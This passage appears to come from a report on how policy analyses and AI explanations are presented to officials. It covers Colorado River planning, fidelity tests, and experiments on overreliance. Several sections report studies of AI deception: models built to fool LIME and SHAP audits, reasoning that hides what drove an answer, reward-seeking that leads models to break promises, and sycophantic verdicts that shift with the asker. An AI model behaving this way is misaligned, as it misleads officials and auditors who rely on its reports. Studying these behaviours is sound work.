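This plan scored very well on the measure the analysts had chosen. Suppose a cautious plan cuts deliveries by half a million acre-feet in each of ten years, while a reckless one cuts nothing for 29 years and then six million acre-feet in the last. A program that counts only the years of shortage will rank the reckless plan higher, because it has one such year and the cautious plan has ten.

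The analysts found the problem by looking at the lake levels each plan produced in simulation, which they could judge because they knew what a reservoir is for. Alan Butler, one of the modelling team's leaders, told Jenkins that Borg found many solutions that were perhaps optimal on some measure but looked absurd when examined. Explaining the score would probably not have helped, because an accurate explanation could have been that the plan did well by avoiding cuts in nearly every year.

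Adding an objective, such as the size of the largest cut, would have shown the fault in the scores. It would not have removed the plan, because a plan with fewer shortage years than any other is non-dominated however badly it scores on everything else. Someone would still have had to reject it, either by limiting the largest cut or after inspecting the plan.

In the end, the Bureau and the water managers devised their own strategies and used Borg's as a benchmark. Rebecca Smith, who leads the Bureau's modelling for the Lower Basin, compares Borg's results to a dartboard. Without them, she says, her team might guess that a strategy was good but would not know how much better it could be. Laura Lamdin, an engineer at the agency that supplies urban Southern California, values being able to test ideas quickly for what she calls "handcrafted strategies".

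This is a sensible job for an opaque program. Negotiators who adopt a plan have to defend every part of it to their own farmers and cities, and a rule is hard to defend if its only justification is that a search program found it. A benchmark only has to show that better results are possible. Analysts still need to remove the absurd plans first, because a plan with one shortage in 30 years makes every responsible plan look poor on shortage frequency.

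### From baffling briefings to a public website

The Bureau first tried to explain the method to the states in 2012, when it brought in RAND researchers to brief their technical staff. The staff understood little of the abstract language of decision science. Carly Jerla, who already led the Bureau's modelling team, told Jenkins, "I don't know that any of us really even understood what was happening." These people worked in water management, so a minister would probably not have understood the briefing any better.

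The Bureau taught the method well before it had results to present. Between May and November 2023, it gave six webinars on the river model, hydrology, reservoir operations and deep uncertainty. States, tribes, cities, irrigation districts, environmental groups and Mexico took part.

In November 2023 the Bureau of Reclamation also opened a public website, the *Post-2026 Operations Exploration Web Tool*. Users could design a strategy for the two lakes or choose from hundreds on the site, set their own goals, and see how robust the strategy was and when it failed. The site tested strategies in more than 8,000 combinations of river flow, demand and starting conditions. It kept the source of each strategy anonymous, so a state could try out a concession without its rivals learning of it. The results appeared on parallel-axis charts, which Jenkins says looked like tangled yarn to newcomers but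 became readable with practice. The Bureau offered personal help to anyone who felt overwhelmed.

By November 2025 the site had 791 registered users, who had created 356 strategies. At least 435 users had therefore created none, though they may have explored other people's. By the time the site closed in March 2026, the number of strategies had passed 500.

According to the Bureau of Reclamation, the website played a major part in shaping the Maximum Operational Flexibility alternative and helped federal agencies set the goals behind Enhanced Coordination. These two alternatives protect Lake Powell best, which is the strongest sign that some users learned a lot from the website. But these users designed their plans with the same river model and the same kind of test that the Bureau later used to score them, so high scores were to be expected. The Bureau assumes that many other users also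 gained valuable knowledge, citing the number of registrations and the steady use of the site, but neither measures understanding.

### A decision without an agreement

The seven states did not agree on a plan. The January draft listed five alternatives without a preferred one, and the states missed a federal deadline in February. On 31 July the Bureau published the final version with a sixth alternative, which it preferred. On 21 August the Interior Secretary, Doug Burgum, signed the record of decision, the formal document that adopts a plan, together with operating rules for 2027 and 2028.

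The Bureau had intended to set rules that would last about 20 years. Instead, it adopted a ten-year framework with no fixed operating rules. The framework sets limits, such as annual releases from Lake Powell of between 5 and 12 million acre-feet, and the government expects to write new rules within those limits every two years. Snider (2026), in *Interior advances Colorado River plan with ‘draconian’ cuts for Arizona*, observes that this divides the dispute into smaller ones without resolving it.

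To compare the framework with the other alternatives, the Bureau simulated a typical set of rules that the framework might produce. Under those rules, Lake Powell stays above 3,500 feet in 62 per cent of months in the driest group of futures, where the river averages under 10 million acre-feet a year for a decade. Under Maximum Operational Flexibility, it does so in 87 per cent of months. That alternative also scored 87 per cent in the January draft, but the January figure is a share of all futures over 34 years, while the July figure is a share of months over ten very dry years. An official who noticed the match could easily conclude that drought makes no difference to this alternative.

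The July results also show that in those very dry futures, even the three most protective alternatives leave Lake Mead below 975 feet in 49 to 59 per cent of months. The Bureau of Reclamation says in its summary that unprecedented cuts might not be enough to stabilise the reservoirs.

The explanations had some effect on the plan. The framework requires consultation on further action when forecasts put Lake Powell below 3,500 feet or Lake Mead below 1,000. This follows the method's intended approach, in which planners identify the danger in advance and leave the hardest choice until it comes near. The analysis was not the only basis for the Lake Powell threshold, because 3,500 feet is just ten feet above the level at which the dam stops generating power. Outsiders could also use the results in their arguments. The *Conservation Groups' Joint Comment Letter* urged the Bureau to build a plan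 from the elements that the analysis had shown to work, instead of picking one alternative. The letter also warned against substituting emergency management for planning, a criticism that may yet apply to two-year rules.

The explanations could not settle who should go without water. For 2027 and 2028, the Bureau modelled a way of sharing cuts that the Lower Basin states had proposed. Arizona would lose 760,000 acre-feet and California 440,000, out of a total cut of 1.5 million. From 2029, the Bureau assumed that the legal order of priority would apply unless the states agreed otherwise. Arizona would then lose about 1,160,000 acre-feet of the same total, and California would lose nothing. Lake Powell's levels were identical under the two ways of sharing cuts that the Bureau modelled for the Supply Driven alternative, so the sentence about the ten-year drought would be equally true whichever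 state took the loss. Arizona's governor, Katie Hobbs, objected in July to "draconian" cuts that would fall mostly on her state, and a clearer account of lake levels would not have addressed that objection.

It is harder to say whether the explanations brought the states closer together. *Why Colorado River negotiations stalled and how they could restart* (Schlatter and Megdal, 2026) notes that all negotiators worked from the same data in earlier rounds. This time, despite the webinars and the common website, the Upper and Lower Basins each put their own assumptions into the Bureau's model. Each side could then have a faithful explanation of its own results and still disagree with the other about the river. Schlatter and Megdal also blame weak federal leadership, political polarisation and the lack of a neutral facilitator.

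The analysis may also have made agreement harder. Jenkins reports that it was a mixed blessing for water managers because it forced hard questions into the open, which Coyle saw as a danger to political compromises. We can't test this, because we don't know how the negotiations would have gone without the analysis. But the dispute does not look like a misunderstanding. By September 2025, water use exceeded the river's inflow by at least 3.6 million acre-feet a year, and the Upper Basin states were publicly refusing to take any cuts. Under the Bureau's example timetable, the states have until May 2028 to propose the next set of rules themselves.

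## Testing whether the explanation is true to the analysis

The Bureau of Reclamation set the cut-off in the sentence about the ten-year drought so that about nine in ten predictions of success would be right. Officials seldom get a figure like that, so they judge an explanation by whether it makes sense. This tests its plausibility, not its fidelity, which is how closely it matches what the analysis does. "The program chose electric buses because they are cleaner" sounds right, but it would be false if the program had given emissions no weight and chosen the buses for their cheap fuel. A true explanation can also sound absurd, such as that the Lake Mead plan did well because it postponed every shortage.

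An official can judge plausibility by reading. To test fidelity, somebody has to run the analysis and compare.

### Counting how often they agree

The easiest test is to apply the explanation and the full analysis to the same cases and count how often their answers match. It works for any explanation that makes predictions, such as a surrogate rule. Suppose a simulation tests a flood barrier in 1,000 storms and the barrier fails in 60. A program reduces the results to one rule, that the barrier fails when a surge of more than three metres arrives at high tide.

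| | Barrier holds in the simulation | Barrier fails in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Rule predicts that it holds | 930 | 40 |
| Rule predicts that it fails | 10 | 20 |

As with the rules for the bus study, high agreement hides the exceptions. This rule matches the simulation in 95 per cent of storms but misses 40 of the 60 failures. Guessing that the barrier never fails would match the simulation in 94 per cent of storms.

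Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, proposes a score that allows for this by comparing the explanation with a trivial guess:

skill = 1 − (error of the explanation ÷ error of the trivial guess)

A perfect match scores 1, and an explanation no better than the guess scores 0. Burger measures error by squaring the difference between two predicted probabilities, which is the same as counting mistakes when the answers are yes or no. The barrier rule makes 50 mistakes and the guess makes 60, so the rule's skill is about 0.17, which describes it much more fairly than 95 per cent does.

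An average can also hide where the mistakes are. Burger trained a small neural network to sort points into two classes, picked 50 points on which it was almost evenly split between the two, and fitted a simple model around each one. The simple models had an average skill of 0.742 over the whole neighbourhood but only 0.258 close to the chosen points. Burger deliberately chose hard cases, but close calls are also the ones officials argue about.

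Agreement can also drop in unusual conditions or for particular groups. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network on Californian house prices, using only the middle 80 per cent of the income range, and fitted a straight-line surrogate to imitate it. The surrogate reproduced about 65 per cent of the variation in the network's predictions for that range and for the richest tenth, but 29 per cent for the poorest tenth. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) found gaps of up to 13.5 per cent in how accurately surrogates imitated a model for particular groups, and the group with the worst explanations was not always the minority. An adviser should therefore ask for separate agreement figures for the groups and conditions that matter to the decision, such as rural passengers or very cold winters.

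Some explanations do well on this kind of test. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) turned explanations into predictors and found that, on the datasets it used, these predictors lost little of the original model's accuracy. It also describes a mistake that an agreement test would catch. If an analyst takes the first set of numbers in one method's output, which is the obvious choice, the official will receive a tidy chart with every effect pointing the wrong way.

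### Changing what is supposed to matter

The next test is to change whatever the explanation presents as decisive and rerun the analysis. If, according to the explanation, the electric plan loses once it costs more than €55 million a year, the analyst can set its cost to €56 million and leave everything else unchanged. The explanation fails the test if the advice stays the same.

The analyst should then change factors that the explanation left out, such as winter temperatures or passenger growth. The explanation fails this test if the advice reverses. The test takes longer because an explanation leaves out far more than it includes, and an analyst in a hurry may be tempted to skip it.

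The changes also have to be possible. Many explanation programs make their test cases by adding random noise to real ones. When Burger did this with American census records, about 73 per cent of the resulting records broke a physical limit, such as the 168 hours in a week. Preserving the usual correlations between the facts did not help. A model's output for someone who works 200 hours a week has no bearing on its advice about real people. With census data, an analyst can draw test cases from similar real records instead. Policy simulations concern the future, for which there are no records, so someone who knows the subject has to check the test cases and remove the unrealistic ones.

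### When explanations disagree

An analyst should also produce the explanation more than once, using different samples. Burger used several sampling procedures to explain 250 predictions from a model of the census data. Changing the procedure changed the weights in the explanations without comparably changing how well the explanations matched the model. Two explanations can therefore pass the agreement test equally well but give an official different reasons.

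Different methods can even contradict each other. In *Rule of Thumb*, Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) explained why a model gave a 30-year-old patient a 23.5 per cent chance of diabetes. According to the SHAP scores, the patient's age raised the estimate, but according to the researchers' own method, it lowered the estimate. Both results may be correct, because the methods measure different things. SHAP measures how the estimate changes when a program alters the age from its average value. The other method measures how much someone should change their guess about the estimate after learning the patient's age. An official who hears only that "age counted in the patient's favour" cannot know which of these the analyst meant.

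Analysts who cannot access the original model have a bigger problem, because they have to explain an imitation of it. The news organisation The Markup audited Amazon's product rankings by training a model on listings it had collected. Rawal and colleagues repeated the audit with five such models, each predicting the rankings with 69 to 72 per cent accuracy. The SHAP scores for The Markup's model ranked Amazon's own brands as the most important factor and product reviews as the second. Another model with the same accuracy gave different scores, so Amazon could dismiss the finding as an accident of the auditors' choice of model. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about using open language models to explain closed ones, so a ministry that uses a commercial chatbot cannot safely explain it by studying an open one.

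It is best to tell the official only what the different explanations agree on. In the diabetes case, both methods ranked glucose as the most important factor. If the explanations agree on nothing that affects the decision, the official should know that.

### Explanations built to deceive

The errors described so far were unintentional, but *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a model's owner can also rig the explanation. LIME explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to artificial cases around it, and SHAP also relies on artificial cases. The researchers built models that made decisions about reoffending, crime and credit purely on the basis of race or gender, then added a detector that could tell real records from artificial ones. Real people got the discriminatory decision, while the artificial cases got a decision based on something harmless,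 so the explanations showed only the harmless factor. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests in a similar way, using software that recognised when a test was under way.

The trick still worked when Rawal and colleagues repeated it in ten experiments. LIME and SHAP ranked the true factor first in at most 5 per cent of cases, with one exception. Their own method uses only decisions about real records, so the detector has nothing to detect, and it ranked the true factor first more than 89 per cent of the time in every experiment. *SHLIME* (2025) proposed another defence. But the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports a proof that limits what any of these defences can guarantee. It shows that an owner can disguise an unfair model even when its predictions are public, as long as the auditor relies on explanations made afterwards and does not inspect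 the model itself.

*SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) shows that a vendor can also manipulate a factor's contribution score without a detector, by recoding the factor before training. For instance, the vendor could sort a continuous quantity into bands.

A finance ministry's own modellers have little reason to go to such trouble, but a supplier might if its contract depends on passing an audit. A government buying an analysis should therefore make sure its auditors can inspect the model and run it themselves.

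### Does a language model's reasoning show what drove its answer?

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer. Madsen and colleagues warn that such text may not reflect what produced the answer. Researchers can test this by planting something that changes the answer and checking whether it appears in the reasoning.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 openly available models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without hints and then with hints pointing to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70 per cent of these, ranging from 40 per cent for the worst model to 90 per cent for the best. The rate was 79 per cent when the hint was a stolen answer key, 54 per cent when it was a Stanford professor's opinion, and only 36 per cent when it was the model's own supposed earlier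 answer. The two lower rates are more relevant to government work, where expert opinions and earlier positions are much more common than stolen answers.

These percentages depend on the grading method. Young's overall figure was 83 per cent under a different one. In 2025, Chen and colleagues had found only 39 per cent for the model DeepSeek-R1, against Young's 75, and 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Young thinks more explicit hints partly explain the gap for DeepSeek-R1.

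The models mentioned the hint much less often in their final answers than in their reasoning. A rough keyword search found mentions in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93 per cent of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. A finished memo corresponds to the final answer, so an adviser who used a model to write one should also keep and read the reasoning.

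Hints that point to an answer are artificial, but models also leave more ordinary influences out of their explanations. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models decide on job applicants, loans and university admissions, and changed one detail at a time. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the application mentioned that the applicant belonged to a minority religion. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the cases where that detail changed the decision. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. Most of the effects were only a few percentage points, but effects of that size can affect many people in a programme with thousands of applicants.

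Models can also argue well for contradictory answers without any planted detail. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models separately whether X was bigger than Y and whether Y was bigger than X. Some models systematically answered yes to both, or no to both, with a coherent argument each time. The highest rate was 13 per cent, while the rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.04 per cent when it reasoned first. An adviser can run the same test in a few minutes by asking whether plan A is better than plan B and then, in a new conversation, whether B is better than A.

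Researchers also alter the reasoning itself. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) cut the reasoning off partway through. If the model still gives the same answer, the missing steps probably did not produce it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserted errors to see whether they would make the answer wrong too, and found that the reasoning's influence depends on the difficulty of the task.

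Training may partly explain why models give unfaithful accounts. Developers train many models with reinforcement learning, in which a grader, often another program, scores outputs and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. A grader can usually assess whether an explanation is convincing, but not whether it describes what produced the answer. A convincing but inaccurate explanation can therefore score as well as a true one, and better if the truth is awkward.

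Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models learn to seek the grader's approval. They took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents implying that the grader rewards finishing the task, and another copy on documents implying that it rewards honesty. Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise and finishing a task. The version from late in the run broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when trained on the documents about finishing the task, and 9 per cent when trained on those about honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent.

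The late version's behavior therefore depended much more on what it had learned about the grader. The researchers tested intermediate versions of one model, and they tested promises rather than explanations of policy. Still, a model that has learned to please a grader might well try to please a minister, who would have trouble noticing.

### Changing words that should not matter

A chatbot's assessment of the evidence on a policy should not depend on who is asking. AlgorithmWatch tested this with a prompt that asked a chatbot to answer two emails about regulating AI, one from the office of Saskia Esken, a Social Democrat, and one from the office of Friedrich Merz, a Christian Democrat. Both emails asked which position the evidence most strongly supported and requested an evidence-based answer that acknowledged uncertainties. Even so, the reply to Esken favoured strong regulation and the reply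 to Merz favoured caution, each with "medium confidence".

AlgorithmWatch attributes the reversal to the change of politician, but the emails also differed in other ways. Esken's office was worried about large companies entrenching their power, while Merz's office was worried about the cost of compliance. The prompt also included an instruction to be as helpful as possible to each recipient. Any of these could have caused the reversal. Real requests often contain all of them, so the result is worrying whichever one was responsible. AlgorithmWatch adds that its tests were small and that similar changes sometimes had no effect. In some cases, the chatbot pointed out that it was being asked to support a particular presumption.

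In another of its tests, a chatbot rated an argument for nuclear power at 0.78 out of 1 when the argument was attributed to an economics institute at ETH Zurich. It gave the same text 0.58 when the text was attributed to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which campaigns against nuclear power. The chatbot said this was because the foundation was unlikely to have made the argument, which is a fair reason to doubt the attribution but not the argument itself.

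*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) reports that the ratings did not change in eight of the 26 runs. Each run was normally one long conversation, so earlier ratings could have influenced later ones. Loi then registered a larger study in advance and collected 2,976 ratings, each through a separate request. GPT-6 Sol rated a national-security argument about AI policy 0.36 when it came from the peace group CODEPINK and 0.64 when it came from College Republicans. It rated a civil-rights argument almost the same for both sources, at 0.74 and 0.72 respectively. The effect therefore depends on how the source and the argument fit together, and GPT-4o showed little of it.

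Other studies have found weaker effects. In *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), models rated an answer only about 0.1 points higher on a seven-point scale when it was labelled as their own, and they corrected every wrong answer regardless of label. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) found that such effects were much smaller in newer models. Neither result rules out bias from political labels, which Loi found in recent models. Human advisers are not obviously safer, since *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that source labels biased people's judgements of bad arguments more than language models'.

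Nobody can predict which change of wording will matter, so an adviser should repeat an important request once with a rival politician's name, once with no name, and once expressing the opposite worry. If the verdict changes, the official should not treat the verdict as a finding about the evidence. Who makes a claim can still be relevant, as Loi argues, when nobody can check the claim directly. The adviser can ask for separate ratings of the argument and the source.

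### Surprising findings and missing doubts

Some government guidance suggests giving the chatbot a role, such as an experienced policy researcher, but this can make its answers less accurate. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested four models on 40 published findings about the effects of policies and other events, including one that fining parents for collecting their children late from day care made them later. Telling the models that they were experienced econometricians cut their accuracy from 81 to 69 per cent. Falsely telling them that analysts agreed the policy had no effect cut it to 57 per cent.

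Asking the models to think step by step raised their accuracy on questions about the direction of an effect by 27 points for findings that matched common expectations, but by only 14 points for findings that contradicted them. Asking ten times and taking the majority answer made little difference, because the models repeated the same mistakes. An adviser therefore shouldn't assume that an answer is correct because the model gives it consistently.

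The weakness may be fading. GPT-5.2 got 94.5 per cent of the surprising directional questions right, compared with 43.2 per cent for the older GPT-4.1. The sample in He's study is also small, and researchers still dispute some of the findings, such as the one that laws allowing people to carry concealed handguns increase violent crime.

A model may leave out doubts that it is able to express. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four models correlations that did not establish a cause, for example that companies using AI had 15 per cent lower labour costs. When asked for an academic examination, the models gave a specific reason for doubt, such as differences between the companies that adopt AI and those that don't, in 92 to 100 per cent of their answers. When asked for management advice, they did so in only 7 to 18 per cent. Okumura then added one sentence: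 "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships." Specific doubts then appeared in 71 to 100 per cent of the answers that had lacked them.

All six of Okumura's scenarios were about companies adopting AI, and in five of them the user asking for advice assumed that the company would act. In the sixth, the user asked how to judge the matter, and three of the four models raised specific doubts every time. An official who asks a chatbot how to present a decision is therefore unlikely to hear that the decision rests on weak evidence. The adviser should ask about causes first.

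### True to an analysis that is wrong

An explanation can pass all of these tests and still mislead, because a faithful explanation reproduces the mistakes of the analysis. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a straight-line model to imitate it. The imitation reproduced 92 per cent of the variation in the network's predictions but explained only 67 per cent of the variation in actual costs, compared with 87 per cent for the network and 78 per cent for a straight-line model trained directly on the costs. Anyone who wanted to understand the costs, rather than the network, would have done better with the directly trained model than with the imitation.

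A faithful explanation of a wrong analysis can still be useful to someone who knows the subject. The pneumonia model rated patients with asthma as low-risk. A faithful explanation would show that the model treated asthma as lowering the risk, and a doctor would immediately see that this is false of real patients. A more plausible explanation that left out asthma would have hidden the error.

Mistakes in a policy simulation can be harder to see. If the bus model overstates winter battery range, an adviser could truthfully report that the model ranks electric buses higher because it predicts the city won't need spare vehicles, and few officials would notice the error.

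## Presenting the analysis without creating false confidence

An adviser can describe a sound analysis accurately and still leave an official worse at judging it, by making the official more confident but no better at spotting mistakes. Many explanations just make people agree with advice more often. Researchers call following wrong advice overreliance. A briefing should aim for appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

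### When readers cannot check the answer

Officials mostly have to judge analyses they could not have done themselves. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) recreated this situation with problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants had finished high school, so they knew some physics, chemistry and mathematics, but rarely enough to solve the problems. Each person saw eight problems with a language model's answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

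There were five groups of 25 people. One saw only the answers, and the others also saw some kind of explanation.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 47% |
| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 44% |
| The model's reasoning | 75% | 54% | 42% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66% | 51% | 44% |
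| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 41% |

People accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw arguments on both sides, and the most when they saw only an argument in favour. The gap was 11 percentage points, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so chance alone could easily shift the difference between two groups by 14 points.

A second set of figures in the same paper gives slightly different results. Because half the answers were right, a group's accuracy is the average of the share of right answers it accepted and the share of wrong answers it rejected. The group with no explanation accepted 60.9 per cent of right answers and had an accuracy of 53.8 per cent, so it must have rejected 46.7 per cent of wrong answers and accepted about 53 per cent. By the same calculation, the share of wrong answers accepted was 58 per cent with the one-sided argument, 55 with the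 model's reasoning, 52 with the summary and 47 with both sides. Showing people the model's reasoning was therefore either no worse than showing them nothing or two points worse, depending on which figures one uses.

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments "significantly increased false trust" compared with no explanation. This is hard to reconcile with their own measure of false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, which was highest with no explanation. The one-sided argument lowered that share because people accepted 14 points more of the right answers and only 4 points more of the wrong ones. In a footnote, Palod and colleagues attribute the high figure for no explanation to participants' limited knowledge. The safer conclusion is that a one-sided argument made people accept answers more often, which did some good and some harm.

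Whether the good outweighs the harm depends on how often the model is wrong. If acceptance rates stayed as they are in the table, one-sided arguments would lead to more correct judgements than two-sided ones once the model was right more than about 64 per cent of the time. But adopting a bad plan usually does a government more damage than sending a good one back for review. If it does five times as much damage, two-sided arguments remain the better choice until the model is right about 90 per cent of the time.

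The participants were also poor judges of which explanations helped. In 83 per cent of cases, they said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5 per cent for the model's own reasoning. But a different model had written the one-sided argument after the first model had answered.

A larger experiment found a similar result for how readily people agree with an AI. In Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues' *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 320 people each judged 20 cases, deciding either whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. They all saw a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right about seven times in ten. Some also saw a short written explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

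The neutral explanations made people follow the AI significantly more often, but no style of explanation changed how often people were right. When the researchers looked for the reason, they found that reliance on wrong predictions had risen at least as much as reliance on right ones. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. Extremely persuasive explanations did not increase reliance further, and they made people slower to decide. An adviser who avoids sales talk has therefore not removed the risk of overreliance, because the neutral explanations had the clearest effect.

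### When readers can check the reasoning

Explanations worked much better in one experiment in Cohen, Feng and colleagues' *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026). Eighty university students answered ten logic questions from the American law school admission test with the help of an AI that was right on six of them. Those who saw only the AI's answers got 48.5 per cent right. Those who also saw its explanations got 72.5 per cent right, compared with 60 per cent for the AI alone. They followed more of its right answers and corrected 47.5 per cent of its wrong ones, while students who saw no explanations corrected 27.5 per cent.

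The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing picture in a grid. In a study with 100 students, seeing the AI's answer more than doubled accuracy compared with working alone, but adding an explanation made no significant difference. In a smaller study, 27 students answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy was 37 per cent alone, 50 per cent after the answer and 49 per cent after the explanation. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, barely changed when they saw the answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation, even though their accuracy had not improved.

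One likely reason for the difference is that readers can check each step of an argument about a logic question against the question itself, which contains everything they need. They can't use a list of facts about a stranger to check whether that person earns more than a certain income, however clear the explanation is. The exam problems offer some support for this idea. A one-sided argument raised accuracy from 47 to 61 per cent among people who thought they might solve a problem given time, but only from 47 to 51 per cent among those who said they could not solve it.

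Being able to check the reasoning can't be the only factor, though. The students could also check explanations written by human experts, but got only 55.5 per cent of the logic questions right with them. Cohen and colleagues used different AI models for the puzzles and the logic questions, and say their experiments cannot isolate the cause. It is also uncertain which explanation is best for someone who cannot check anything. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who said they could not solve a problem did slightly better with the model's reasoning than with arguments on both sides (59 per cent against 57).

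Advisers can make more of the briefing checkable. An official cannot rerun a simulation of bus passengers but can check that €12 million divided by 6,000 tonnes is €2,000 a tonne. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 online participants to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Participants could open the two documents behind each verdict, and overwhelmingly named these as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong. However, they used the documents less when they also had a written explanation, so a fluent summary can draw attention away from the evidence.

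Where the evidence appears also seems to matter. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but people relied less on wrong answers when the AI gave sources or its explanation contradicted itself. Warren and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which people opened at least one of the linked sources only 22 to 28 per cent of the time. A minister is unlikely to open them more often, so the two or three figures that support the advice belong in the briefing itself.

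### What officials do with advice

The participants so far were students or online volunteers, who could lose only a small payment. The best evidence on officials comes from the Netherlands, where Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested for automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine despite evidence against it. Researchers had already found this tendency in aviation and healthcare.

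Participants acted as a school board that had to let one of three new teachers go. They saw a personnel officer's written assessment of each teacher and a score out of ten for the teacher's potential. The researchers told half the participants that an algorithm had produced the scores and the other half that consultants had. They told both groups that the scores were 95 per cent accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written assessment, so participants had to choose whether to believe the score or the assessment.

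| Participants | Dismissed the lowest scorer when an algorithm gave the scores | Dismissed the lowest scorer when consultants did |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Most people in every group ignored the score and dismissed the teacher with the worst written assessment. The source of the score made no significant difference to citizens, but civil servants trusted the algorithm less than they trusted the consultants.

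These results are reassuring about blind deference, but participants could easily turn to a written opinion in plain language that contradicted the score. A minister with a trade-off analysis often has no such opinion. The score in the experiments also came without any explanation. The results suggest that officials can resist a number when given a readable reason to, which is an argument for including the case against the advice in the briefing.

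Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also looked for selective adherence, which means following advice mainly when it fits a stereotype. In the second and third experiments, they gave the lowest-scoring teacher a common Moroccan surname for some participants and a typical Dutch one for others. Citizens dismissed this teacher in 12.3 per cent of cases when the name was Moroccan and 8.6 per cent when it was Dutch, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The difference appeared whether the score came from an algorithm or from consultants.

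Civil servants, by contrast, dismissed the teacher with the Moroccan name less often, at 5.0 per cent against 8.3. They took the survey in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over a childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had wrongly accused families of fraud, many of them of foreign descent, partly on the basis of an algorithm that used nationality. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination, though they accept that some respondents may have given the answers they felt they should give. If the scandal was the reason, its effect may not last.

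Evidence from real decisions is scarcer. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe Stevenson's 2018 study of Kentucky judges, who had to consider a risk score before deciding whether to hold a defendant until trial. Releases rose when the state introduced this rule in 2011, but the increase almost disappeared within a few years. Judges were also more likely to override low scores for black defendants than similar scores for white defendants.

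The two researchers also review work on evidence use in general, which finds that public decision-makers give more weight to information that fits their beliefs and dispute information that doesn't, even when it consists of unambiguous performance figures. A minister who does this will rely too much on analyses that support her beliefs and too little on those that contradict them. Her average level of reliance could still look appropriate, so an adviser should pay attention to which analyses she questions.

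The percentages from online experiments won't carry over to ministers. Officials can ask questions, consult their staff and wait a week, and they usually know the subject better than a volunteer does, but they also have stronger opinions and careers at stake. The experiments also used questions with right answers, so they are better evidence of whether officials will accept a wrong forecast than of how they will weigh jobs against emissions. Still, professional knowledge doesn't guarantee good use of AI. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, cites a trial in which access to a language model did not improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model outperformed them. It seems reasonable to expect explanations to make officials agree with the AI more often too, though nobody has measured by how much.

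### Four things to put in the briefing

A briefing should give the case for and against the advice. Palod and colleagues' results weakly support this, and it also helps with a problem that other remedies don't address. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-driven decision support* (2023) criticises systems that explain only the option the machine has recommended, because the decision-maker learns nothing useful about the others. Its alternative, as Warren and colleagues describe it, is to give the evidence for and against each option instead of recommending one. For a shortlist of three plans, a briefing could include one sentence for and one sentence against each plan.

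There is a risk of false balance. Among participants who already knew how to solve a problem, those who saw arguments on both sides judged only 62 per cent of answers correctly, compared with 80 per cent of those who saw no explanation. These figures rest on very few cases, but a clever objection can obviously unsettle someone who was right. The adviser should therefore say how strong each argument is, with a figure where there is one. Reading the case against takes the official perhaps half a minute. Writing it takes much longer, and the best person to do it is someone who did not work on the analysis, since its authors may not see its weaknesses. (Some researchers have two AI advisers debate each other, but that is a way of checking advice rather than presenting it.)

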